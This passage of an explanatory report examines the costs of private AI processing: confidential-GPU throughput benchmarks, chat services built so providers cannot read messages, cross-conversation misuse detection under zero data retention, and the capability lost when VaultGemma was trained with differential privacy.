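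Training slows down more than tuned serving does, because the chips exchange data constantly. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11 to 13 per cent longer in the usual 16-bit number format and 24 per cent longer in an 8-bit one. At the 16-bit rates, a 100-day run would take 111 to 113 days. Verma and Drean measured losses of 18 to 21 per cent for fine-tuning a whole model. The losses were 30 to 32 per cent for a method that trains only a small set of added weights, because each step does less arithmetic while the delays stay the same.

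### Why the H100 results disagree

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, found penalties larger than the tuned Blackwell figures. They rented a machine with one H100 from Google Cloud and measured a throughput gap of 11.5 to 20.2 per cent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests. They calculated these percentages by dividing the gap by the confidential throughput. Most other studies divide by the unprotected throughput, which would make the range about 10 to 17 per cent.

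The year before, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) reported losses of only 4.4 to 7.5 per cent on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Intel supported the study, which mainly tested Intel's processors. The load probably explains part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. The ETH team varied the batch and prompt sizes, while Wang and colleagues kept a stream of new requests arriving, which gives the processor more scheduling to do. The two machines also had different processors and software. Wang and colleagues did not record where the time went, so nobody can tell how much each of these causes contributed. Model size does not explain the difference, because the ETH team used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and one of Wang and colleagues' two models is about as large.

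Confidential computing usually slows small models most. On a single H200, Verma and Drean found a throughput loss of 8 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1 per cent for one with 70 billion. Schambach and colleagues, using an older version of NVIDIA's serving software, found overheads of 35 to 63 per cent for a similar 8-billion-parameter model, with the highest when it handled one request at a time.

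A larger model can lose more performance than a smaller one if it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In Wang and colleagues' test at a fixed request rate, a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind lost more than a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it does less arithmetic per token than the smaller model, and the fixed delays take up a larger share of its running time. Yin and Wang found the same pattern on the B300, where mixture-of-experts models lost 25 to 28 per cent and ordinary ones 13 to 14.

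A modest loss of capacity can also cause long waits. At 32 simultaneous requests, the larger model in Wang and colleagues' test had reached its limit in confidential mode but not in normal mode. The typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. At higher loads, when both modes were near their limits, the difference shrank to about 10 per cent.

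Faster chips alone don't solve the problem. Yin and Wang ran the same job on two Blackwell chips and found a loss of about 10 per cent on the slower one and 26 per cent on the much faster B300, because the encrypted link had not sped up along with the arithmetic. Chipmakers are working on a standard that would let an AI chip read a confidential machine's memory directly, with encryption in the hardware, but none of the systems in these tests supported it.

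### What the slowdown would add to a serving bill

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on serving its models and runs every request in confidential mode. If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction *L*, the developer needs 1/(1 − *L*) times as many chips for the same output. The figures below are based on the assumption that spending grows in proportion to the number of chips.

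| Throughput lost | Where this loss appeared | Extra chips | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Tuned serving on B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 2.0% | $204 million |
| 7.5% | Highest loss in NVIDIA's and the ETH tests | 8.1% | $811 million |
| 16.8% | Highest loss under varying load on an H100 (Wang and colleagues) | 20.2% | $2.0 billion |
| 35% | Standard software on one B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 53.8% | $5.4 billion |

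Better software could save most of the $5.4 billion, so a frontier developer would not pay that much for long. For a company of that size, the relevant cost is probably in the first two rows of the table. The developer also needs to provide this protection only to customers who ask for it. If they account for a tenth of its traffic, a 2 per cent loss costs about $20 million.

The running cost of confidential computing falls more heavily on small providers than on the largest ones, unless somebody supplies the small ones with tuned software. A small provider may not have engineers who can modify serving software, and it has fewer simultaneous requests over which to spread the fixed delays. When Verma and Drean ran a large model on eight B300s with standard vLLM, the server kept only 52 per cent of its normal output with one request at a time and 70 per cent with 32 simultaneous requests.

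The protection can also bring in revenue. Many companies will not send their data to a model developer, and developers do not want to hand over their weights. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing as a way for a developer to run a proprietary model in a customer's data centre while keeping control of the weights. Such sales would cover the cost in the first row of the table if they brought in $204 million in extra profit.

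### Costs outside the benchmarks

Engineering may be the largest cost that the throughput figures omit. The fix for the blocked copy was not yet standard in the main serving programs in June 2026, so Asad and Grunseid built their own. The change can be small (one of Yin and Wang's patches has about 30 lines), but someone has to find the cause first and check it again whenever the software changes. Developers also have to rethink some familiar techniques, such as speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. This normally saves time, but Verma and Drean found that it roughly tripled the confidential overhead on one chip.

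Engineers also lose some of the tools for finding such problems. Confidential mode turns off detailed profiling and some timing functions on the AI chip, because their output could reveal protected data. Programs that use those timers to choose the fastest method may choose a slower one, so engineers have to use another clock instead.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up time. Attestation takes about a second, but in Yin and Wang's tests, loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the default software. They reduced this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several encrypted channels at once. Slow loading matters most to a provider that often switches models on the same chip. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an H100 and found that the unprotected machine had 45 to 70 per cent higher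 throughput, almost entirely because it loaded models faster.

Confidential chips can also be hard to rent. Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that only Microsoft and Google offered confidential H100s in production, and Google offered only one per machine. A developer that needs many chips in a particular region may have to wait or pay more, and no benchmark includes the delay or extra expense.

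The largest gap in the evidence concerns work spread over many servers. Ordinary AI chips can send data over a network directly to chips in another machine. Confidential mode blocks this route on the B200, so the data must pass through the processors and their staging areas at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a rate of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between unprotected ones. Frontier training runs use thousands of chips, so the 11 to 13 per cent measured on eight is not a safe estimate for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that confidential computing is not ready to attest a whole frontier run because it does not support several chips. The eight-chip tests show that this reason is out of date, but they do not show that the method works for thousands. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends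 encryption to a full rack of 72 chips.

### What the protection does not promise

The benchmarks measure speed and do not test whether the systems are secure. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, a feature that stops unapproved software from loading at start-up, and they do not claim that their configuration was secure.

Confidential computing mainly protects against software-based threats, such as a compromised operating system or a curious administrator working remotely. Even against these, it needs careful set-up. Schambach and colleagues warn that an administrator of Kubernetes, the program many companies use to manage their servers, can log in to a confidential machine and read its data unless the application guards its own keys. NVIDIA says its packaged version does not cover flaws in the application, attacks that shut the service down, or networks and storage outside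 the protected hardware. On B300 servers, customers also cannot attest the software that controls the switches between chips, so they have to trust the operator with it.

The protection is much weaker against an attacker with physical access to the machine. In 2025, university researchers showed that such an attacker could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker could then defeat NVIDIA's attestation and run AI workloads without the protection. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

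This weakness is partly a result of designing for speed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says that designers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep the overhead very low, so customers must trust the cloud company to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that an older Intel design resisted this kind of attack, but that Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance. A version that withstood physical attack might well be slower than the benchmarks suggest.

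A guarded building may be enough to keep a bank's documents from a cloud company's staff, but not from a capable state, which could order the operator to open the building or might run the data centre itself. A state that obtained a chipmaker's signing keys could also forge attestations. For checks between states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore requires hardware whose start-up protections nobody can disable without leaving a trace, and treats confidential computing as a useful addition.

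## Chat services whose provider cannot read the messages

A large developer with well-tuned software can run confidential chips at nearly full speed. But a provider that cannot read its users' messages also loses training material, information that advertisers pay for, an easy way to find faults and its usual way to spot criminals. Apple accepted these losses for part of its service in 2024. Meta, Google and OpenAI have since done the same for parts of theirs, though what each loses depends on how it makes money.

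### From Apple's servers to OpenAI's test

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for owners of recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, at no extra charge. The device handles simple requests itself and sends harder ones to servers that Apple builds from its own chips. It encrypts each request it sends so that only an approved server can open it, and the server deletes the request after answering. Apple's administrators cannot log in to read requests. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay comparing such services, explains that the data should stay hidden even from a provider with root access, or full control of the server's operating system.

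Outsiders can check much of Apple's system. Apple lists the software its servers run in a public log, where anyone could detect a change to an old entry, and phones send data only to servers running software in the log. Researchers can run the same software on a Mac to look for flaws, and Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious ones. Outsiders still have to trust the chips, which Apple designs.

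Meta built a similar service because WhatsApp promises end-to-end encryption, under which only the people in a conversation can read it, and an ordinary AI server that summarised their messages would break that promise. Private Processing, which Meta introduced in 2025, generates the summaries inside trusted execution environments instead. On 13 May 2026, Meta also announced private conversations with its chatbot (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*).

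Incognito Chat is a new feature for ordinary users of WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. According to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*, Meta does not store these conversations, and the messages disappear by default. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) adds that WhatsApp can still see that somebody used the feature. Meta designed the app to compare the server's software with a list held by an outside company before sending anything, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still raised questions about verification in August.

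Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It supports certain features of Pixel phones, such as one that finds useful details in the owner's messages and email, and it is meant to hide the data from Google as well as from outsiders. The security firm NCC Group, which Google hired to review the system, concluded that Google had greatly limited the risk of exposure, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose the data. This is weaker than a guarantee that nobody can read the data, but the same limit probably applies to any system in which one company controls the hardware, the software and the building.

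In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a report, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, on how a provider could process requests without exposing them. Anthropic offered no such service that year, so outsiders could examine only the design.

OpenAI presented Private Inference at a developer conference on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a few business customers on 25 November. These customers can use attestation to check the hardware that hides their data from OpenAI. Other companies can register their interest, but Faisal reports that OpenAI has given no date for general release, and 凤凰网 reports that it has not published a price. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details or the testers' names, so people outside the test have little to examine. The project's leader at OpenAI said the company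 was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand.

### Why the loss depends on the business

Apple earns most of its money from devices, and a reputation for privacy helps to sell them. Its main loss is training material, because it cannot collect conversations from its private servers, while other companies use real conversations to learn which answers fail. In 2025 Apple described a partial substitute that uses artificial emails written by the company. The phones of people who share usage data report which of these most resemble their owners' real emails, and apply differential privacy to the reports.

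Siri still lagged behind its rivals, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. A shortage of user conversations to learn from may have contributed, but Siri had trailed for years before Private Cloud Compute existed, so this is weak evidence that privacy protections hold back a developer's models.

Debugging is also harder. An ordinary server keeps detailed logs, so an engineer investigating a bad answer can look up the request that caused it. Apple's private servers send out only measurements that the company's engineers specified and reviewed in advance. If a user complains about an answer, nobody at Apple can read the conversation unless the user sends it.

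A company that sells advertising could lose more by being unable to read messages. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot to choose which advertisements and posts they see in most countries. Somebody who asks about hiking, for example, may start to see advertisements for boots. Meta could not do this if it were unable to read the conversations. A protected server could in principle choose the advertisement, but a click on it would reveal something about the conversation.

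Nobody has published a figure for the advertising revenue a provider loses when it cannot read conversations, but Meta's revenue gives some idea. Meta took in about $160 billion from advertising in 2024. If readable conversations raised that by 0.125 per cent, they would be worth $200 million a year, about what a 2 per cent slowdown would cost a developer that spends $10 billion a year on serving its models. An increase of 0.125 per cent is small for such personal information, so Meta could easily lose more money from reduced advertising than from the slowdown.

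Meta limits the loss of advertising value by making privacy a separate mode. If a tenth of conversations move to Incognito Chat, it loses roughly a tenth of that value. Many people will also want to return to old conversations, which they can't do once the messages disappear. Meta may have had legal reasons for accepting the loss. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) reports that Meta launched the mode while facing legal and regulatory pressure in several jurisdictions over its data practices.

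Google sells both phones and advertising, and its privacy choices reflect both businesses. It uses Private AI Compute for features that draw on a phone owner's personal data, but it keeps conversations from the main Gemini app by default and uses some of them to improve its products.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their models, would lose little training material by making business customers' conversations unreadable to themselves, because neither company trains on those customers' data without permission. They would mainly lose the ability to detect misuse. OpenAI does train on the conversations of ChatGPT's ordinary users unless they opt out, and in January 2026 it said it would test advertisements in the cheapest plans. If it could not read those conversations, it would lose training material and some of the advertising value that Meta gives up.

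Being unable to read messages also benefits the provider. In late 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the New York Times and other publishers suing it over copyright. A provider that cannot read conversations has none to hand over. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists this benefit and another that matters more to frontier developers, which is protection against theft of the model's weights. If the weights are decrypted only inside the protected hardware, a thief has to break the same protection that guards users' messages. A developer worried about theft may want the hardware for that reason alone, and can then offer private processing at little extra cost.

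### Misuse that no single conversation reveals

A provider can run automatic checks on each request and then discard it. These checks miss people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A conscientious security engineer might have either conversation.

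An illustration with invented numbers shows how much linking requests can help. Suppose an automatic check finds 5 per cent of innocent requests suspicious and 20 per cent of an attacker's. Used on single requests, it wrongly flags one honest request in twenty and misses four-fifths of the attacker's. Now suppose it links 40 requests from each account and raises an alarm if at least six look suspicious. It then catches 84 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1.4 per cent of innocent accounts. (The calculation treats the requests as independent, which real ones are not.)

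This check has to store only 40 yes-or-no results, not the conversations. Keeping the conversations as well lets someone read them to find out whether an alarm was right, and lets a company that discovers a new kind of attack search for earlier cases of it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that OpenAI and Anthropic both use signals derived from conversations but disagreed about how much of the original text a provider also needs (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026).

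Anthropic at first kept business customers' conversations with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, starting when it released the models on 9 June 2026. The rule applied even to organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic left its consumer plans unchanged because it already kept consumers' conversations.

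OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, though OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can investigate it. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI promises that its staff will not see content, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps those images for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

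Anthropic moved close to offering such a service on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which conversations can stay in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords. Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys and whether to rely on fully automated review. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available later in the autumn.

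Customers carry much of the cost, though the storage and traffic charges they pay their cloud companies under Anthropic's system are probably small. A company that sends a million requests a day, each with 100 kilobytes of text, and keeps them for 30 days would hold 3 terabytes. At Amazon's usual list prices, storage and traffic would come to about $500 a month, roughly what a security analyst costs for a day.

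The analysts are the larger expense. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts. Gogia makes the same point about OpenAI's system, which moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than eliminating it. A bank already employs people who watch for staff misconduct and are cleared to read confidential files. A small company without a security team may leave alerts unreviewed.

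Sending alerts to the customer works well if a criminal has stolen the customer's password, because the customer wants to stop the misuse, but badly if the customer is the criminal, who then learns what the system has noticed. OpenAI's design handles the second case better because OpenAI gets its own signal and can close the account. Both companies also restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, and checking who a customer is makes up for some of what the provider can no longer see.

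OpenAI has to act on very little information, though. A terrorist and a hospital studying a dangerous virus might both produce alerts in the same category, and OpenAI cannot tell them apart unless the hospital chooses to share its conversations. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can improve both safety and privacy, but treats appeals and incident handling as open problems.

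Frequent updates also make the monitoring hard to verify. A customer who wants proof that it sends out only a category and a severity could use attestation to check which program is running. But the provider must change that program often because attackers adapt, and somebody has to examine each new version. Publishing the program for public inspection would also show attackers what it looks for. Gogia thinks such a system is entirely feasible to build and that verifying it is the hard part.

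### How far customers pushed Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI sellers had different data retention rules for the same kind of customer, which gave an unusually clear test of whether customers reward privacy. Anthropic predicted in its risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, that keeping data would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses did object, because the rule made it hard to use the best models with sensitive information.

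Anthropic announced its replacement 13 days after OpenAI's preview. It must have started designing the system earlier, because it had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. News of the plan had also leaked around the time of OpenAI's announcement. The competition may have affected the timing of Anthropic's announcement more than its decision to build the system.

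The interim terms in the announcement are better evidence of commercial pressure. Anthropic said that eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. It therefore suspended the 30-day rule for them without a substitute in place, though it had defended the rule as necessary for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic presumably trusted these customers, which reduces the risk, but it still gave up a safeguard it considered important.

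In terms of the two-developer model, the more private firm stood to gain the business *d* instead of losing it. With the original numbers, a firm is then better off by 4 if it adopts, whatever its rival does, so both adopt without any law. The company that had done more than its rival to monitor for misuse was at a disadvantage. Competition can therefore speed up the adoption of a privacy technology while disadvantaging firms whose safety measures conflict with it.

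These customers have legal and contractual reasons to want this privacy. Anthropic reports that a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Rules also restrict who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. One customer says in the announcement that the new safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it previously could not. Companies choose such quotations to promote their products, but the claim is plausible, and it would mean that the safeguards bring in new sales as well as protect existing ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same case for Private Inference, saying that better privacy "will make frontier AI useful for a lot more work".

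The episode is weaker evidence of demand for proof. Zero data retention is a promise in a contract, and a customer cannot see whether the provider keeps it. The businesses that objected to Anthropic's rule mostly wanted that promise restored. Some asked for more, such as control of the keys and the storage, but this doesn't show how much they would pay for attested hardware. The price of Private Inference and the number of companies that choose it over an ordinary contract will be better evidence.

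Businesses get these services first partly because they can bargain. A bank's lawyers can refuse to sign, and the provider would then lose a large contract. The provider also gives up less by agreeing, since it was not training on the bank's data anyway. Ordinary users have less bargaining power because each one pays little or nothing and few read the terms. The provider would also give up more by offering them these services, since their conversations are useful to it.

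The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's commitment does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Even subscribers to the most expensive individual plan cannot get the protection that OpenAI is testing with businesses. People on these plans can stop OpenAI from training on their conversations and can use temporary chats, which OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days. Neither setting prevents OpenAI from reading a conversation before it is deleted.

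Apple and Meta offer private processing to the public for free, so their services don't show whether ordinary people would pay for it. The head of OpenAI's project called the November test a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone". OpenAI would need far more confidential chips than it has so far to extend it to everyone, and would have to do without the conversations it now uses to improve ChatGPT.

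## VaultGemma and the price of training with differential privacy

Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and repeat them word for word, including personal details. Confidential hardware can hide a conversation while a model answers it, but it does not prevent this memorisation. Differential privacy limits memorisation by adding noise during training, which also makes the model less capable. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy from start to finish, which gives an idea of how much capability is lost.

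### What an epsilon of 2 guarantees

The coin-toss survey needed only ε, which caps the influence of any one record. The noise that developers use to train language models occasionally breaks a strict cap, so the definition needs a second parameter, δ (delta), as a small allowance. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard version. A training method *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record and any set *O* of possible results,

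Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, including a record in the training data can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from an allowance of about one in nine billion for δ. If somebody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain email was in the training data, no amount of studying the model can justify raising that estimate above 88 per cent. If they start at 1 per cent, the limit is 7 per cent. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker will usually learn much less.

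### Clipping, noise and accounting

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights in many small updates. For each batch of examples, the software calculates a gradient, the direction to move the weights so that the model predicts those examples better. In ordinary training, one unusual example can change an update a lot. Private training calculates a separate gradient for each example and shortens, or "clips", any longer than a set limit, say 1. Adding or removing one example then changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1.

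The software then adds noise to the sum, using a separate random number for each weight. For VaultGemma, the typical size of each number was 0.61 times the clipping limit.

The developer also has to account for the privacy lost over the whole run. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, give the basic rule that two computations with a limit of ε each have a combined limit of 2ε. If losses added up this way over VaultGemma's 100,000 updates, the guarantee would be worthless. The real total is much lower, partly because each batch was random. The data contained roughly 13 billion sequences and a batch about 518,000, so any given sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a particular batch. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the combined loss, and developers use it to work out how much noise a chosen ε requires.

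### What counts as one record

The guarantee applies separately to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together, according to the model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025) by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues. A person whose details appear in many sequences therefore gets much weaker protection than an ε of 2 suggests. Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in Google's announcement of the model that protecting all of a user's data together would be a better choice where the developer knows which data belong to whom. Developers usually don't know this for text collected from the web.

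Repeating a document in the training data quickly weakens the guarantee. Google's mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Comparing a model trained on all seven copies with one trained on none means applying the limit seven times, so the ratio can reach e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is hardly a limit.

Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. Google took about a million samples of that text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even allowing for errors in up to a tenth of the tokens, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

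A random sample consists mostly of text that appears once or a few times, which models seldom memorise. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on a similar mixture, and 10.7 per cent for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. This result and the lack of detectable memorisation in a random sample are both consistent with the guarantee, which covers single sequences and was never meant to hide text repeated across the web. But a customer who hears "no detectable memorisation" may expect repeated text to be protected too.

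### How far the model falls behind

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that is 50% larger. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
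| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This is slightly generous, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and scores higher than VaultGemma on three of the six tests. VaultGemma scores close to chance on the harder science questions, most of which offer four answers.

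Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 design and data rather than from privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also tested Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data but is twice its size. They asked each model to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and used software to check the claims. On average, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with just over 50 per cent for both non-private Gemma models. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although its training ended before the reference articles existed. None of these models matches VaultGemma in everything but privacy, so the size of the privacy penalty is uncertain, but all the comparisons suggest it is large.

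Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model makes things up when it hasn't learned the facts, rather than leaving them out. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 13 or below, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The experiment was tiny, and a larger dataset would allow less noise for the same ε, so these thresholds don't carry over to a model like VaultGemma.

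### Why more chips do not close the gap

Large batches help because the noise does not grow with the batch. VaultGemma's noise of 0.61 on each of a billion weights has a total length of about 19,000. If the gradients of 518,000 sequences, each clipped to a length of 1, all pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of 518,000, and the noise would be about 4 per cent of that. With a batch of 1,024 and the same noise setting, the noise would be 19 times as long as the longest possible sum. Real gradients point in many directions, so the noise is larger relative to their sum than these figures suggest.

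The same arithmetic favours small models. A model with a hundred times as many weights receives a noise vector ten times as long, while the length of each example's contribution is still capped at 1. The larger model also needs more computing per example, so a fixed computing budget allows only smaller batches.

McKenna and colleagues measured the combined effect by training models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. With 10²² arithmetic operations to spend, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for an ordinary one. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, while private training at an ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. (Developers often train small models far beyond the 20-token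 rule, so the real difference in computing is smaller than these figures suggest.)

Past a certain point, extra computing hardly helps. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the model stops improving at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. To go further, the developer must gather data from more people or accept a weaker guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations.

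A frontier developer that trained its main model privately would therefore have a worse product however much it spent, whereas a developer that loses 2 per cent of its throughput to confidential computing can buy 2 per cent more chips. The experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones, so the exact numbers may not hold at that scale. However, Google's updated version of these scaling laws predicted VaultGemma's final loss, the measure of its prediction error, to within 1 per cent.

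### What research in 2026 has improved

Researchers have made private training more efficient since VaultGemma. *DP-λCGD* (2026) improves on the standard method by correlating the noise between updates so that some of it cancels out, and it uses almost no extra memory. Google already uses correlated noise for Gboard, its phone keyboard. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026), Wang, Bu and Zhang show how to tune the learning rate (the size of each update) on a small private model and reuse it on a larger one, which saves many trial runs. They tested this on models up to the GPT-2 family.

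A developer can also train on public text without noise first and apply differential privacy only when training on sensitive data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) reports that choosing the mixture of public datasets with a differentially private method improves the private training. But the public text has to resemble the private data. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple network, that starting from public data can give worse results than training from scratch if the public and private data differ enough.

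These gains are useful, but five or six years is a large gap to close. There is no public sign that any frontier developer, including Google, trains its main model with differential privacy.

### Whether a law could remove the cost

A watermarking law can keep a company from losing customers, because its rivals' products change in the same way and remain about as useful. A law requiring differential privacy would also put the companies it covers on an equal footing, but by making all their models worse. Suppose the cost *c* in the two-developer model is 8 instead of 3. Each firm then gets −3 if both adopt and 0 if neither does. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms are better off if neither adopts, so a law cannot help them by coordinating their choices.

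The law would also favour developers outside its reach. If it set back the companies it covered by five years, any outsider less than five years behind would overtake them. A government could apply the rule to every model sold in its market, as the European Union does with watermarks, but its citizens would then have worse models than people elsewhere, and many would download better ones.

I find this argument convincing against requiring developers to train whole frontier models privately with present methods. Regulators could not solve the problem by allowing a very large ε. McKenna and colleagues found that even at an ε of 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone finding out whether a record was in the data, the best way to train is still closer to training at an ε of 1 than to ordinary training.

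The payoffs in the model leave out the people whose records are in the data, and a legislature may reasonably decide that their privacy is worth some loss of quality, just as it accepts that safety tests delay new drugs. The argument is also weaker against narrower rules, such as one that requires differential privacy only for hospital records or private messages. If a developer may not use such data without protection, training on it with added noise makes its model more capable than leaving it out. Most of a frontier model's training text is less sensitive, and adding noise to protect every sentence of an encyclopedia sacrifices a great deal of quality for little privacy.

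### Uses that leave the main model alone

In private fine-tuning, the developer trains the main model normally and adds noise only while adapting it to sensitive data. Google offers a free software library for this, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a complete workflow for companies with their own data.

Private fine-tuning has had mixed results so far. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 new Wikipedia articles. On scientific topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 52.1 to 56.1 per cent, while private fine-tuning at an ε of 16 raised it to 53.6. On AI products new to the model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent, and private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8. The noise reduced the benefit of the new data but did not noticeably damage what the model already knew.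 However, private fine-tuning does not protect the original training data, and the VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model private can give a false sense of security.

Differential privacy reduces the accuracy of usage statistics much less than that of a trained model. Training VaultGemma required adding noise to a billion numbers 100,000 times, whereas usage statistics need noise only in the totals. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google learns what people record with the Recorder app on its phones. Users who have agreed to help improve the app send encrypted transcripts to a trusted execution environment, where a model sorts them into topics such as reminders or business meetings. Google receives only the totals, with enough noise to give each user an ε of 1. If each user adds at most one recording to a total, standard noise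 at that setting changes the total by about 1 on average, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000.

Knop and Liu apply the idea to chatbot conversations, producing summaries from keywords that many conversations share. With stronger privacy, the summaries covered fewer topics, but in one evaluation AI judges preferred the private summaries to ordinary ones up to 70 per cent of the time.

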